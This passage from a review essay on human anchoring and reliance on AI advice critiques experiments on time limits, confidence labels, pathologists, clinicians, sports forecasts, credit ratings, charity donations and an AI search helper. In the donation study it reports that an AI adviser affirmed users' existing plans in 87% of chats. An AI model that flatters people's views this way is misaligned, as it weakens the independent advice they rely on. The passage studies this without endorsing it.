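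Participants disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. A line fitted to all four time limits rises by 1 percentage point per second, or 15 points over the full range. The 95% confidence interval is 0.1 to 1.8 points per second, so the effect over 15 seconds could be as small as 1.5 points or as large as 27. Each time limit covered only two reversed cases per person, or 94 answers in all.

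Disagreement with the other 28 predictions stayed close to 10% at every time limit. This suggests that extra time made people more selective. If it had only made them more inclined to disagree, they would have rejected more of these 28 predictions too.

However, the reversed predictions were unusual errors. If 58.3% of the 36 predictions were right, the 21 correct ones were all among the 28 that the researchers left alone, so the AI made seven errors of its own. A disagreement rate of 10% on those 28 is 2.8 predictions, so participants caught at most 40% of the AI's own errors, even if every disagreement fell on one. They caught a larger share of the reversed predictions at every time limit. Those were easier to catch because the facts on the screen supported the opposite answer. When a statistical model makes its own error, the facts it used usually support its wrong answer, so a person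 looking at the same facts has little evidence that it is wrong.

Collins suspects that the 10% figure is itself a mistake in the chart, because it is so low. The second experiment gives this some support. Its assisted groups agreed with the AI's confident predictions 84% to 88% of the time, so 90% agreement across confident and unconfident predictions looks high by comparison.

The first experiment also had no group that worked without the AI. Some participants would have given the same wrong answers without seeing the reversed predictions, so the AI did not cause all of the 33% agreement that remained at 25 seconds. The experiment does not show whether people working alone would have improved as much between 10 and 25 seconds.

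### A rule for dividing up limited time

Even if more time helps people move away from wrong answers, an organisation checking thousands of flagged invoices can't spend long on each one. Rastogi and colleagues therefore asked how to divide a fixed amount of time among many cases.

Under the formula for team accuracy from the previous section, time spent moving away from the AI's answer raises accuracy when the AI is wrong and lowers it when the AI is right. Since nobody knows in advance whether the AI is right, Rastogi and colleagues use the probability it attaches to each prediction as a stand-in. They call the AI confident when that probability is at least 0.75 and unsure otherwise.

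Write A_unsure(t) and A_sure(t) for the accuracy of the person and AI together when the person has t seconds. The policy rests on one assumption, which has two parts. For any two times with t₁ < t₂,

A_unsure(t₁) ≤ A_unsure(t₂)

A_sure(t₁) ≥ A_sure(t₂)

So more time never hurts when the AI is unsure, and never helps when it is confident. The best policy follows almost at once. Give every confident case the shortest time allowed, t_min, and put all the time saved into the unsure cases. With N cases and T seconds in total, the longer time t_max satisfies

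(share unsure) × t_max + (share confident) × t_min = T / N

If half the cases are confident and half are unsure, and time per case must average 17.5 seconds with a minimum of 10, giving each confident case 10 seconds leaves 25 for each unsure case. Compared with giving every case 17.5 seconds, this gives unsure cases more time and confident cases less. Neither change can lower a case's expected accuracy, so the total cannot fall. By the same argument, this split does at least as well in expectation as assigning 10 or 25 seconds at random.

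The reasoning behind the assumption is that a person with no time accepts the AI's answer, so the team is exactly as accurate as the AI. With more time, the team's accuracy moves toward what the person would achieve alone. This raises accuracy if people do better than the AI when it is unsure, and lowers it if they do worse than the AI when it is confident. Rastogi and colleagues would still keep the minimum time above zero in practice, because an AI's confidence may not match how often it is right.

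The second part of the assumption is weaker. In the first experiment, extra time did no visible harm on the predictions that the researchers had not altered. If people can catch some of the AI's confident errors without rejecting more of its correct answers, then extra time also helps when the AI is confident. The policy would still work if each extra second added more accuracy when the AI is unsure than when it is confident, but a designer would have to measure those gains for the specific task.

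### The second experiment: time and a confidence label

Rastogi and colleagues tested the policy on 479 people, using the same student task and again telling them that the AI was 85% accurate. This time, instead of reversing predictions, they weakened the AI by training it on only seven of the ten facts that participants saw. The three missing facts were weekly study hours, time spent out with friends and enrolment in extra educational support, which ranked second to fourth in importance. Participants therefore had useful information that the AI lacked.

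The test had 40 cases, with the AI confident on 20 and unsure on 20. The researchers assigned participants at random to five groups. One group worked alone and four saw the AI's predictions:

| Group | Seconds per case | Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy where the AI was wrong and unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| Constant time | 17.5 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| Random time | 10 or 25 at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
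| Confidence-based time | 25 if unsure, 10 if confident | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| Confidence-based time with label | 25 if unsure, 10 if confident | 61.9% | 43.8% |

One group also saw a label rating the AI's confidence on each case as "low" or "high", so they knew why they had more or less time. The AI alone was right 60% of the time. The labelled group did better than that by a statistically significant margin, but no group with AI help did better than the people working alone.

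When the AI was wrong and unsure, seeing its answer lowered people's accuracy by about 25 percentage points. Having less time doesn't explain the drop, because the confidence-based group had 25 seconds on those cases, the same as the people working alone, and still did far worse.

The AI must have helped people on other cases, since overall accuracy hardly changed. The reported figures allow a rough estimate of how much. The AI was right on 60% of all cases and 70% of the confident ones, so it was right on about half of the unsure ones. Out of 40 cases, that gives ten errors on unsure cases and six on confident ones. People working alone got 61.8% of the unsure errors right and 29.8% of the confident ones, or about 8 of the 16. To reach 61.9% overall, they must have been right on about 70% of the 24 cases that the AI got right. The constant-time group must have been right on about 80% or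 more of those 24 cases, unless it somehow did better than people working alone on the AI's confident errors.

Extra time by itself helped very little. On the cases where the AI was wrong and unsure, the confidence-based group had 7.5 seconds more than the constant-time group. The slope from the first experiment predicts a gain of about 7.5 points, but the actual gain was 1.1. The second experiment is the better guide to the effect of extra time in practice, because it had ten times as many participants and used the AI's own errors.

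Shorter times did not have the expected effect either. The confidence-based group had only 10 seconds on cases where the AI was confident, which should have kept its members close to the AI's answers. They agreed with 84% of the confident predictions, against about 88% in the constant-time and random-time groups. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that this group came to distrust the AI because its members had longer only on cases where the AI was unsure and often wrong, which may have made it seem worse than it was. The explanation is plausible, and it would mean that a time limit can affect how much people trust the AI as well as how long they think.

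Adding the label raised accuracy on the unsure errors from 37.5% to 43.8% with the times unchanged. But as Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge, no group saw the label while working at a constant pace, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the label from that of the time policy. People may need the extra seconds to act on a warning of low confidence, or the label might have worked as well alone. The difference matters to designers because adding a label takes almost no effort, while spending 25 seconds on each case adds up.

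The label's benefit was also smaller than it looks. A gain of 7.4 points over the constant-time group on a quarter of all cases should have raised overall accuracy by nearly 2 points, but the two groups differed by only 0.4 points. The discrepancy may be noise, or the labelled group may also have rejected more correct predictions. Collins interprets the charts the second way and finds that, in every group, following fewer wrong predictions went with following fewer right ones.

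### Was it anchoring bias?

Collins accepts that the AI's wrong answers pulled people toward them, but objects to calling this anchoring bias, because participants had good reason to believe the 85% figure, which their training had confirmed. To lose no accuracy on the AI's errors, participants would have had to ignore the AI completely in those cases, and they couldn't know which cases those were. Collins compares them to someone whose child says a coin is normal and then flips two heads. It is sensible to keep believing the coin is fair, or very nearly so.

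Rastogi and colleagues' model supports this objection. They define the AI's term as the probability of its output as the person perceives it. A belief that the AI is 85% accurate therefore belongs inside that term, and someone who acts on it correctly has a β of 1. A researcher who used the AI's true accuracy instead would see a bias that isn't there. The same person would seem to have a β of about 2 if the true accuracy were 70%, and about 5 if it were 58.3%, as in the first experiment.

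The reversed predictions allow a more direct check. Before the reversal, the AI had given the true answer in these eight cases a probability of 60% to 80%, or odds of between 1.5 to 1 and 4 to 1. If a participant read the facts as well as the AI did and believed it was 85% accurate, that accuracy would favor the displayed answer by 5.67 to 1, outweighing the facts in all eight cases. Without bias, that participant would have followed every reversed prediction. Participants rejected about half of them even with 10 seconds, so they followed the AI too little given the accuracy the researchers had told them to expect.

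This calculation uses the model's assumption that the facts and the AI's output are independent evidence, but they were not independent, because the AI had used the same ten facts. A participant who understood this might have been right to treat a prediction that clashed with the facts as a malfunction. Some participants may also have doubted the 85% figure. Still, the calculation shows that agreement with a reversed prediction is not evidence of bias unless we know how much agreement to expect without bias.

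*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) sets a general rule that researchers can call a decision flawed only if they gave participants enough information for a perfectly rational person to find the best answer. Of 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that drew conclusions about flawed human judgement, only 10 met this standard in at least one condition. Some other studies gave participants enough information, but it was false. Most often, the researchers stated one accuracy for the AI and then showed cases on which its accuracy was different. The study by Rastogi and colleagues was not in the sample, but it has the same problem.

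Rastogi and colleagues used the false figure because they wanted to induce anchoring and had only a short training session to do it. They also argue that the gap is realistic, because AI is often used on cases that differ from those its developers tested it on, and its accuracy then drops while people's trust does not. Collins (2026) replies in *The AI behind the curtain* that the false figure makes the experiment harder to interpret, because the researchers had deliberately given participants grounds for trust.

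The realism argument supports studying the situation, but it gives little reason to call the result anchoring bias. The result could instead come from a false belief about the AI's accuracy, which ten more seconds per case would not correct.

The stated accuracy also cannot explain the effect of time in the first experiment. Participants had the same figure in mind whether they had 10 seconds or 25, and the researchers randomized the time limits, yet disagreement rose with more time. This is the best evidence in the study for anchoring and adjustment. Collins points out that it rests on one test that barely reaches significance, in a study without preregistration or public data. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same answers might have given a different result.

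Even if the effect is real, it doesn't show whether people adjust from the AI's answer or defer to it, because, as Collins points out, the two look the same in a yes-no decision. Either way, people would disagree with the AI more at 25 seconds, because it takes time to read ten facts and notice that they don't fit the prediction. In the worked example, where β is 1 throughout, a participant who has read half the record might find that it favours a pass by only 2 to 1. Combined with a prediction of a fail from an AI that is 70% accurate, this gives a 46% chance of a pass, so the participant agrees with the AI. After reading the rest, the participant finds that the record favours a pass by 4 to 1 and disagrees with the AI.

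Three changes to the design would help to tell these accounts apart. The study could add a group without the AI at each time limit. If that group improved on the eight reversed cases as much as the assisted participants did, the extra time was probably going into reading. The study could also ask participants how accurate they think the AI is. The most direct test would copy the wheel-of-fortune experiment and show participants a "pass" or "fail" that they know is random. Any shift in their answers toward that result would be bias, whatever they believed about the AI.

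### Time in other experiments

If people anchor on whatever comes first, then those who answer before seeing the AI's recommendation should move toward it when they have more time. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which participants who answered first were more likely to abandon their own answer for the AI's if they had more time. Together with the first experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, this fits the idea that time weakens the influence of a starting point, whether it came from the AI or the person. Both results also fit a simpler explanation, that people with more time take in more of whatever they saw second.

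*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that time pressure increased over-reliance on AI advice shown after people had given their own answer. Neither account easily explains this result. If pressure made people stick more closely to their first answer, over-reliance should have fallen. The increase was marginal, however, and may depend on whether people felt rushed while forming their own answer or while considering the AI's. Under pressure, showing the AI's answer first was also faster than showing it afterwards and about as accurate, so designers who avoid the AI-first order for fear of anchoring may lose speed without gaining much accuracy.

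In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer over a decision were more likely to reject advice, whether it was wrong or right, much as Collins found across the groups in the second student experiment. Participants with more at stake took longer but tended to defer to wrong advice more often, although this second difference was not statistically significant. Participants chose how long to take, so some may have spent longer on the cases where they already doubted the AI.

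## Anchoring in professional and numerical judgements

The pass-fail experiments asked online workers a yes-no question. Numerical estimates let researchers measure how far a person's answer moved, and professionals can weigh the advice against their own knowledge. In experiments with numerical estimates and with professionals, people's answers shifted towards the AI's, though some clinicians hardly moved from their first answer.

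### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

Before a laboratory runs a genetic test on a tumour, a pathologist estimates what percentage of the cells in the sample are cancerous. If the true share is too low, the test can miss a mutation. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) gave this task to 28 pathology experts, 15 of whom had more than 15 years of experience. Each expert estimated the percentage in 20 images without AI, then assessed the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a 10-second countdown. The AI was a working cell-detection model that was highly accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the rest.

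Experts did better with the AI. Their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

Rosbach and colleagues measured automation bias and anchoring separately. For automation bias they used the 25% of tumour cells that direct DNA sequencing requires, and counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value. They then looked for cases in which the expert had been correct alone, the AI was wrong, and the expert was wrong with the AI. There were 38 among the 560 aided estimates, or about 7%. For anchoring, they fitted the aided estimates as a weighted combination:

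aided estimate = constant + 0.55 × unaided estimate + 0.44 × AI estimate

The two measures can capture the same behaviour. An expert who moves from 20% to 30% because the AI gave 40% has moved halfway to the AI's estimate and also crossed the threshold. An expert who moves from 50% to 60% because the AI gave 70% has moved just as far but hasn't crossed the threshold.

The 7% is a share of all aided estimates, including those where the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong, so the chance that wrong advice overturns a correct judgement must be higher. When experts followed the AI across the treatment threshold, they changed 38 correct judgements to wrong ones and corrected 29 wrong ones. An AI can bring estimates closer to the truth on average and still move more of them to the wrong side of the threshold than to the right side.

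There were 19 of these reversals with the countdown and 19 without, so time pressure did not make them more common. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that it made them more severe, because the average error in the overturned cases was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without. That comparison is only descriptive, and the 8.4-point gap could easily be chance, because the 19 cases on each side are widely scattered and the standard error of the difference is roughly 6 points.

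The evidence that time pressure strengthened anchoring looks firmer. The weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and a related measure of reliance, which also runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017). But no group made the second round of estimates without the AI, and this affects all the weights.

Suppose an expert ignores the AI and estimates each image afresh, with new random errors about as large as the AI's. The expert's first estimate and the AI's estimate are then equally accurate, so they predict the second estimate equally well. The fitted equation would give each a weight of nearly 0.5, although the AI had no influence. Real errors partly repeat, since the same confusing patch of cells can mislead the same person twice, and that would put more weight on the first estimate. The fall in average error also suggests that the experts did use the AI. Still, some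 of the 0.44 may reflect only a second look at the image. The countdown adds to the problem because it made the first estimates less accurate, and a less accurate first estimate predicts the second one less well whether or not the expert relies on the AI.

The same doubt applies to a more encouraging result. The weight on the AI's estimate was 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Experts may have recognised bad advice, but in many of the cases where the AI was closer, the expert's first estimate was unusually far off. A fresh look would tend to bring the expert closer to the truth, and so closer to the AI, even without advice.

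Even if the whole 0.44 is the AI's influence, it isn't necessarily too much, since 0.5 would be the right weight for an AI that is as accurate as the expert and whose errors are independent of the expert's.

### Clinicians who keep their first answer

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Under what influence*, applied a set of measures to four earlier medical studies with more than 15,000 decisions. They report 330 clinicians in total, but the groups they describe add up to 314. All four studies used the person-first order.

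One of the measures covers anchoring on one's own first judgement:

self-anchoring = odds of keeping a wrong answer when the AI is right / odds of correcting a wrong answer when the AI is right

Both odds are calculated over all decisions in the study. A value of 1 means that clinicians kept these wrong answers as often as they corrected them. The measure of automation bias is calculated in the same way, but it compares the answers clinicians abandoned with those they kept when they were right and the AI was wrong.

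| Study | People | AI accuracy | Answers changed | Self-anchoring | Automation bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 12 | 80% | 6% | 6.94 | 0.02 |
| Endoscopy videos | 274 | 80% | 8% | 1.90 | 0.21 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 21 | 70% | 10% | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| Spine X-rays | 7 | 78% | 24% | 0.20 | 0.19 |

In a study by Campagner and colleagues, radiologists reading MRI scans ended up agreeing with the AI on 71% of the scans but switched to its answer on only 3%. In nearly all the cases where they agreed, they had chosen the same answer before seeing the AI's advice. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they kept the wrong answer about six times as often as they corrected it. The researchers conclude that the radiologists overlooked correct advice too often, and suggest an information campaign about what the technology can do.

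That conclusion depends on how accurate the radiologists were. Working alone, they were right 79% of the time, almost exactly as often as the AI. If their errors were independent of the AI's, the AI would have been right in only about 52% of disagreements, and a radiologist who knew both accuracy rates would have had almost no reason to switch without other evidence. In the ECG study, people working alone were right 56% of the time and the AI 70%, so by the same calculation the AI would have been right in about 65% of disagreements.

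The self-anchoring measure does not account for this. A clinician who never changes an answer gets an infinite score for self-anchoring and zero for automation bias, even if the AI is worse than the clinician. The score of 6.94 means that the radiologists rarely moved towards correct advice, but that may have been reasonable given what they knew.

Less experienced clinicians changed their answers more often. In the ECG study, novices changed 25% of their answers after seeing the AI's diagnosis, and experts changed 6%. Residents reading X-rays changed 31%, against 18% for sub-specialists. In the endoscopy study, by far the largest, the rates were nearly equal, at 9% for trainees and 8% for specialists. ECG novices also benefited more from the AI's diagnosis. Their odds of being right roughly doubled, while the gain for experts was small and uncertain.

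Campagner and colleagues present these results mainly to illustrate their measures. They made many comparisons without correcting for multiple testing, and the X-ray figures come from only seven people.

### The same number from an AI or an expert

The clinical studies used only one kind of adviser. If people anchor on an AI because they think highly of AI, the same number should influence them less when it comes from someone else. Wunderlich, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?*, tested this just before the 2024 Olympic Games with 273 people, many of them recruited through sports teams and coaches. Participants estimated the chance that a given team would win each of up to 24 matches in men's football, handball or field hockey.

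For each match, a participant saw either no extra information or a probability labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. The researchers had actually calculated a realistic probability from betting odds and shifted it up or down. The high and low versions were about 15 points apart on average. Participants saw the number first, as in the AI-first order.

Estimates were 4.75 points higher after a high number than after a low one, which gives an anchoring index of about 0.32, close to the 0.36 for the wheel of fortune. The effect was 5.4 points for numbers labelled "AI" and 4.1 for those labelled "expert", but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.156). The data are compatible with the effect of AI-labelled numbers being anywhere from half a point weaker to about 3 points stronger than that of expert-labelled ones. People were slightly more confident after seeing a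 number labelled "AI", by 0.1 on a six-point scale.

Afterwards, 51% of participants said neither source had helped them, 29% named the expert and 17% named the AI. Those who said neither had helped still changed their judgements by 2.7 points, so people's own reports are a poor measure of whether they used the advice.

Wunderlich and colleagues call the pull toward the number shown a bias, but some of it probably improved the estimates. Without any extra number, participants tended to rate the named team's chances too highly. Their estimates averaged about 52% after a high number and 47.5% after a low one, while the betting odds implied about 45%. The low numbers were deliberately wrong, but they moved estimates toward the odds. Participants had no stake in the result, and some may not have believed the labels.

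People who rated their knowledge of the sport at 7 or more out of 10 moved by 4.1 points, and the others moved by 5.9. The researchers did not test whether this difference was statistically significant.

### When there is a second anchor

A credit analyst rating a company often has last year's rating, a first impression and an AI's advice. *When Can AI Reduce Individuals' Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments in which 257 business students in South Korea each rated 30 companies on a 20-grade scale. The students gave their own rating, saw the AI's, and could then change theirs only if they answered "yes" when asked whether they would accept the advice. In the second experiment, students also saw the company's previous-year score before giving their first rating.

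The students accepted the advice in 2,520 of 7,710 decisions, or 33%. Otherwise their first rating stood, so the weight of advice was zero in two thirds of cases. The size of the disagreement had opposite effects on whether they moved and how far:

| For each extra grade between the student's rating and the AI's | Without last year's score | With last year's score |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the chance of accepting the advice | +7.1 points | +5.0 points |
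| Change in the share of the gap covered, once accepted | −0.2 points | −1.4 points |

A student five grades further from the AI was about 35 percentage points more likely to accept its advice in the first experiment and 25 points more likely in the second. After accepting, that student moved a smaller share of the way toward the advice, about 1 percentage point less in the first experiment and 7 points less in the second.

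Lee and colleagues had expected the second anchor to weaken the influence of the first rating, but by this measure the influence grew stronger. This may be because the students had already seen last year's score when they made their first rating. The rating probably reflected that score, so the score gave them a reason to trust the rating instead of competing with it. Showing last year's score after the first rating would be a better test of two competing anchors.

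The AI was more accurate than the students, and those who moved further towards it ended up closer to the true grade. This suggests the students gave it too little weight. However, they chose how far to move, so other differences between them could explain part of the link. They also had little way of knowing how good the AI was. The researchers told them only that it would not always be right, and the students saw their own overall results only at the end of each session.

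### Preferring the AI without following it

Unlike judgements of medical images and credit grades, a decision about how much to give to charity has no right answer that would give people a reason to move towards a good adviser. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked participants to divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation, and promised to carry out the winner's decision with real money. Before deciding, some participants discussed the choice in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest had no discussion. Of the 572 participants, about 150 served as advisers and 423 made a decision.

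| Adviser | Average donation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI | £25.8 | £21.9 to £29.7 |
| Another person | £28.3 | £24.5 to £32.2 |
| None | £30.4 | £26.2 to £34.5 |

None of the differences in reliance was statistically significant. Yet participants rated the AI's advice as more convincing and of higher quality than the human advice, and the AI as more trustworthy, each by about 0.9 standard deviations.

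The advice may still have affected donations. The result is compatible with AI advice lowering them by about £10 compared with no advice. Averages would also miss any changes that cancelled out because some people gave more after the chat and others gave less.

It also isn't a test of anchoring in the way the Olympic experiment was, because nobody assigned participants a high or low suggestion. The AI named an amount in 64% of its chats and human advisers in 33%, and the amounts averaged £36.7 and £35.9 respectively. When the researchers asked the AI to make the decision itself, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, but in conversation it suggested roughly what another participant would have. Maier and colleagues attribute this to the AI accommodating the user's point of view, and 87% of the AI advisers affirmed what the person was planning, compared with 47% of the human ones.

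The strongest anchor in this experiment may have been the amount participants themselves had in mind at the start. Those with an adviser stated a preferred amount before the chat, and that amount accounted for about 69% of the variation in what they finally gave, after allowing for the type of adviser. Much of this is because people have stable preferences, but an adviser that adapts to a person's opening figure also gives them little reason to change it.

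### What could account for the differing results

These studies disagree partly because they measure influence differently. The pathologists gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.44 in their own estimates, but they followed it across the 25% threshold in only 67 of 560 cases (12%). That rate is within the 6% to 24% range for changed answers in the four diagnostic studies. A doctor's estimate can move a long way towards an AI's number without changing the decision that depends on it. Brewer and colleagues found much the same with irrelevant anchors.

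Other differences could matter too, but the experiments varied only some of them:

| Difference | Tested within these experiments? |
|---|---|
| AI or human source | Yes, by random assignment, for sports estimates and donations |
| Time limit | Yes, for the pathologists |
| A second anchor | Yes, by comparing the two credit-rating experiments |
| Expertise | Measured, but nobody can assign it at random |
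| AI's answer before or after the person's | No |
| How accurate the AI is compared with the person | No |
| Money at stake, or a question with no right answer | No |

Most results on expertise, including the diagnostic and Olympic ones, suggest that knowledge reduces anchoring without removing it. Pathologists with more than 15 years of experience gave the AI about 0.18 less weight than those with under five, though only two people were in the latter group. This doesn't show that experts are less biased. They may move less toward the advice because they have less to gain from it, as the ECG results suggest, or because they are too sure of themselves.

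The radiologists and credit raters may have stuck to their own answers because they had committed to them moments before seeing the AI's. The Olympic participants had no earlier answer, and the pathologists had given theirs two weeks before and may not have remembered it. But these groups also differed in task, training and incentives, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of answering before seeing the AI's answer. Fogliato and colleagues varied this order in their re-arrest experiment and found no clear effect on accuracy.

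The accuracy of the AI relative to the person may matter more than any of these. Radiologists who were as accurate as their AI hardly changed their judgements, while ECG novices with a more accurate AI changed theirs a great deal, as we would expect if both groups were using the advice sensibly. To distinguish sensible use from anchoring, an experiment would have to give the same clinicians AI systems of different known accuracy and test whether they adjust the weight they give the advice as much as they should.

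## Measuring effort when people search with an AI helper

A clinician who sees an AI's diagnosis makes one decision about it, but an engineer tuning a machine tries one setting after another and has to decide when to stop. An AI can therefore change how much work the engineer does as well as which setting they choose. Gurney and colleagues designed their dial-tuning task to measure this. People tried fewer settings once an AI helper joined them, and they ended up with slightly worse results, mainly when the task counted points as losses. The researchers suggest that some participants trusted the helper too much. The drop in the number of settings tried is clear, but this explanation is less certain because several things changed when the helper arrived.

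### The hidden landscape

Participants saw two dials, each with 24 positions labelled A to X. Each of the 24 × 24 = 576 possible settings had a hidden value. The settings are like a landscape in which one dial moves a person east or west, the other moves them north or south, and the value is the height of the ground. The aim was to find the highest point, and participants could learn the height of a spot only by setting the dials and clicking a button.

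A program generated a new landscape for every task, with heights from 0 to 32. Simple landscapes had one peak and rugged ones had four. The tallest peak was always 32 and the others were between 26 and 32. Neighbouring settings differed by at most about 3.3 points, so each reading gave some information about nearby settings.

On a simple landscape, a person can succeed by trying a neighbouring setting, keeping it if its value is higher, and repeating. On a rugged landscape, the same method can end on a peak of 27 with no sign that a peak of 32 exists elsewhere. A list below the dials recorded every setting tried and its value, and participants decided when to stop and finalize their choice.

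Gurney and colleagues measured effort by the number of settings people tried. They classed a new setting as exploration if it was more than two steps from every setting seen so far, and as exploitation, or fine-tuning, if it was closer. After trying [A, A], for example, [A, D] is exploration and [A, B] is fine-tuning. A good search needs both, because exploration finds promising areas and fine-tuning looks for better settings within them.

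The researchers recruited 400 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and analysed data from 397. Each person completed one simple and one rugged task alone, in random order, and then one of each with the helper. The study took about 15 minutes and paid $2 plus a bonus of up to $2.

### How the helper worked

In the last two tasks, the helper took over the right dial. It could not see the landscape either, so it had to learn by trying settings. Participants knew an AI would help them but not how it worked.

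Suppose the dials are at [F, M] and the person turns the left one to H. The helper then compares keeping its own dial at M with moving it, say to S. It picks either [H, M] or [H, S], and the screen shows only that setting and its value. The person can then take another turn or stop.

The helper used a version of simulated annealing, a search method that Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi (1983), in *Optimization by Simulated Annealing*, adapted from the way physicists simulate large systems of particles. In metallurgy, annealing means heating a metal and cooling it slowly. The search method has a "temperature" that falls as the search goes on. It always accepts a better setting, and in the standard version it accepts a worse one with probability

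P(accept) = e^(−d / T)

where d is the number of points lost and T is the temperature. At a temperature of 6, the method accepts a loss of 3 points 61% of the time. At a temperature of 1, it accepts the same loss only 5% of the time. Early on, this lets the search leave a low peak and cross a valley to a higher one. Later it settles down and climbs. The helper also made longer jumps at the start and shorter ones as the task progressed.

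A person who stops after a few turns therefore stops while the helper is still making long jumps and accepting worse settings. Stopping that early would harm the result less with a helper that moves only to better settings from the first turn, at least on a landscape with one peak.

### Losses, gains and a known best value

The experiment crossed gain-loss framing with an anchor. In the gain frame, participants collected points and saw values between 0 and 100. In the loss frame, they tried to lose as few points as possible and saw values between −100 and 0. In both frames, each landscape covered only a 33-point range, placed at random on the scale.

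Half the participants in each frame also saw an anchor, the best attainable value, just above the dials. Unlike the number on the wheel of fortune, this anchor was true and useful. Without it, someone who sees a value of 60 can't tell whether they have reached the top or could still find a 92. They can sensibly stop if they know the best value is 61, but should probably carry on if they know it is 90.

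The anchor in this experiment was therefore more like a target than a starting point. A person who tried fewer settings because of it was using good information, so the change in their behaviour is not evidence of anchoring bias.

People who did not see the best value may have had anchors too. *Complex Choice* (Gurney and Miller, 2019), a set of slides on an earlier version of the task, reports that participants anchored on the first value they submitted. *Understanding How Humans Make Decisions* (Gurney, 2025), an essay about a companion study of people searching alone, adds that people without an explicit anchor tended to use their experience on earlier tasks. Someone whose last landscape peaked at 45 might be happy with a 60 on the next one and stop too soon. By the time the helper appeared, everyone had two earlier tasks to compare with.

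### Fewer settings and slightly lower scores

Landscapes with more peaks are higher on average, so Gurney and colleagues divided the height of each person's final choice by the average height of the landscape. They then added up the two adjusted scores from the solo tasks and the two from the tasks with the helper.

| Across two tasks | Alone | With the helper |
|---|---|---|
| Settings tried | 43.2 | 30.4 |
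| Settings that explored | 13.4 | 13.6 |
| Average share of a person's settings that explored | 44.7% | 61.2% |
| Total adjusted score | 3.718 | 3.613 |

People tried 12.8 fewer settings with the helper (95% confidence interval 9.5 to 16.2), a fall of 30%. The number of settings they tried while exploring hardly changed, so essentially the whole reduction came from less fine-tuning. Gurney and colleagues suggest that participants expected the helper to do the fine-tuning for them.

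Scores fell by 0.105, or 2.8% (confidence interval 0.036 to 0.175). About four fifths of the drop came from the simple landscape, where the average score fell from 2.175 to 2.091. On the rugged landscape, the change was about 0.02 and not statistically significant. This pattern is consistent with people fine-tuning less, since climbing is all they have to do on a simple landscape. The helper could also be responsible, because accepting worse settings to escape lower peaks mostly wastes turns on a landscape with only one peak.

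The adjusted score is a noisy measure. Finding the peak of a landscape with an average height of 12 gives a score of 32/12 = 2.67, while finding it on one with an average of 13 gives 2.46. The gap between these two perfect results is twice the average effect of the helper. Because landscapes varied at random, this should make the comparison less precise but not bias it. However, scores on simple and rugged landscapes aren't comparable. Participants scored lower on the rugged ones partly because their higher average height lowers the best possible score. Measuring how many points each choice fell short of the peak would have avoided both problems.

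### Where the drops were largest

Gurney and colleagues then compared the changes between the groups:

| Group | People | Change in settings tried | Change in adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss frame | 193 | −20.0 | −0.186 |
| Gain frame | 204 | −6.1 | −0.029 (not significant) |
| Best value shown | 196 | −6.4 | −0.121 |
| Best value hidden | 201 | −19.1 | −0.090 (not significant) |

The first two rows and the last two divide the same 397 people in different ways. The frame and the anchor each had a clear effect on the change in settings, with no significant interaction between them. If the two effects simply add up, the averages imply that people in the gain frame who knew the best value barely reduced their settings. People with either the loss frame or a hidden best value, but not both, would have reduced them by about 13, and people with both by about 26. Gurney and colleagues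 likewise report that the gain-frame group with the anchor was the only one whose effort did not fall significantly.

Only the frame made a significant difference to scores. Participants in the loss frame had a larger drop in score with the helper than the others did, by 0.156, which matches the paper's discussion. The paper also describes the loss-frame scores as "significantly better", but the measure is each person's solo score minus their score with the helper, so a larger value means a larger drop.

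The printed confidence interval for this difference, 0.185 to 0.294, is also wrong, since it doesn't contain the estimate of 0.156. The reported test statistic implies an interval of about 0.018 to 0.294, so the printed lower limit is probably 0.0185 with a zero left out. The corrected interval only just excludes zero, so the true gap between the frames could be very small.

Gurney and colleagues conclude that participants in the gain frame worked less and scored about the same. But their figures are compatible with anything from a 0.07 rise in score to a 0.13 drop, which would be larger than the average drop for the whole sample.

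### Did people rely on the helper too much?

In the abstract, Gurney and colleagues write that some participants trusted the helper too much, especially in the loss frame, and made worse choices as a result. They are more cautious in the discussion, where they write that participants may have relied on the helper too much, assumed it was better than it was, or worked badly with it because they didn't know how it functioned. The researchers did not ask participants what they thought of the helper, so the experiment can't separate these possibilities. Several features of the design also allow explanations in which nobody trusted the helper too much.

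**Everyone worked alone first.** No group carried on without the helper, so fatigue, boredom and practice could have contributed to the drop. The reported differences between successive tasks imply these averages:

| Task | Settings tried |
|---|---|
| First alone | 22.4 |
| Second alone | 20.8 |
| First with the helper | 15.6 |
| Second with the helper | 14.7 |

People already tried 1.7 fewer settings on their second task than on their first. Had that decline continued at the same rate, it would account for 6.8 of the 12.8 settings lost, a little over half. The 1.7 is uncertain, and the true trend could be zero or steep enough to explain the entire drop. Still, the fall of 5.1 when the helper was introduced was much larger than the falls before and after it, which a steady decline would not produce, so something about the new set-up probably reduced the number of settings people tried.

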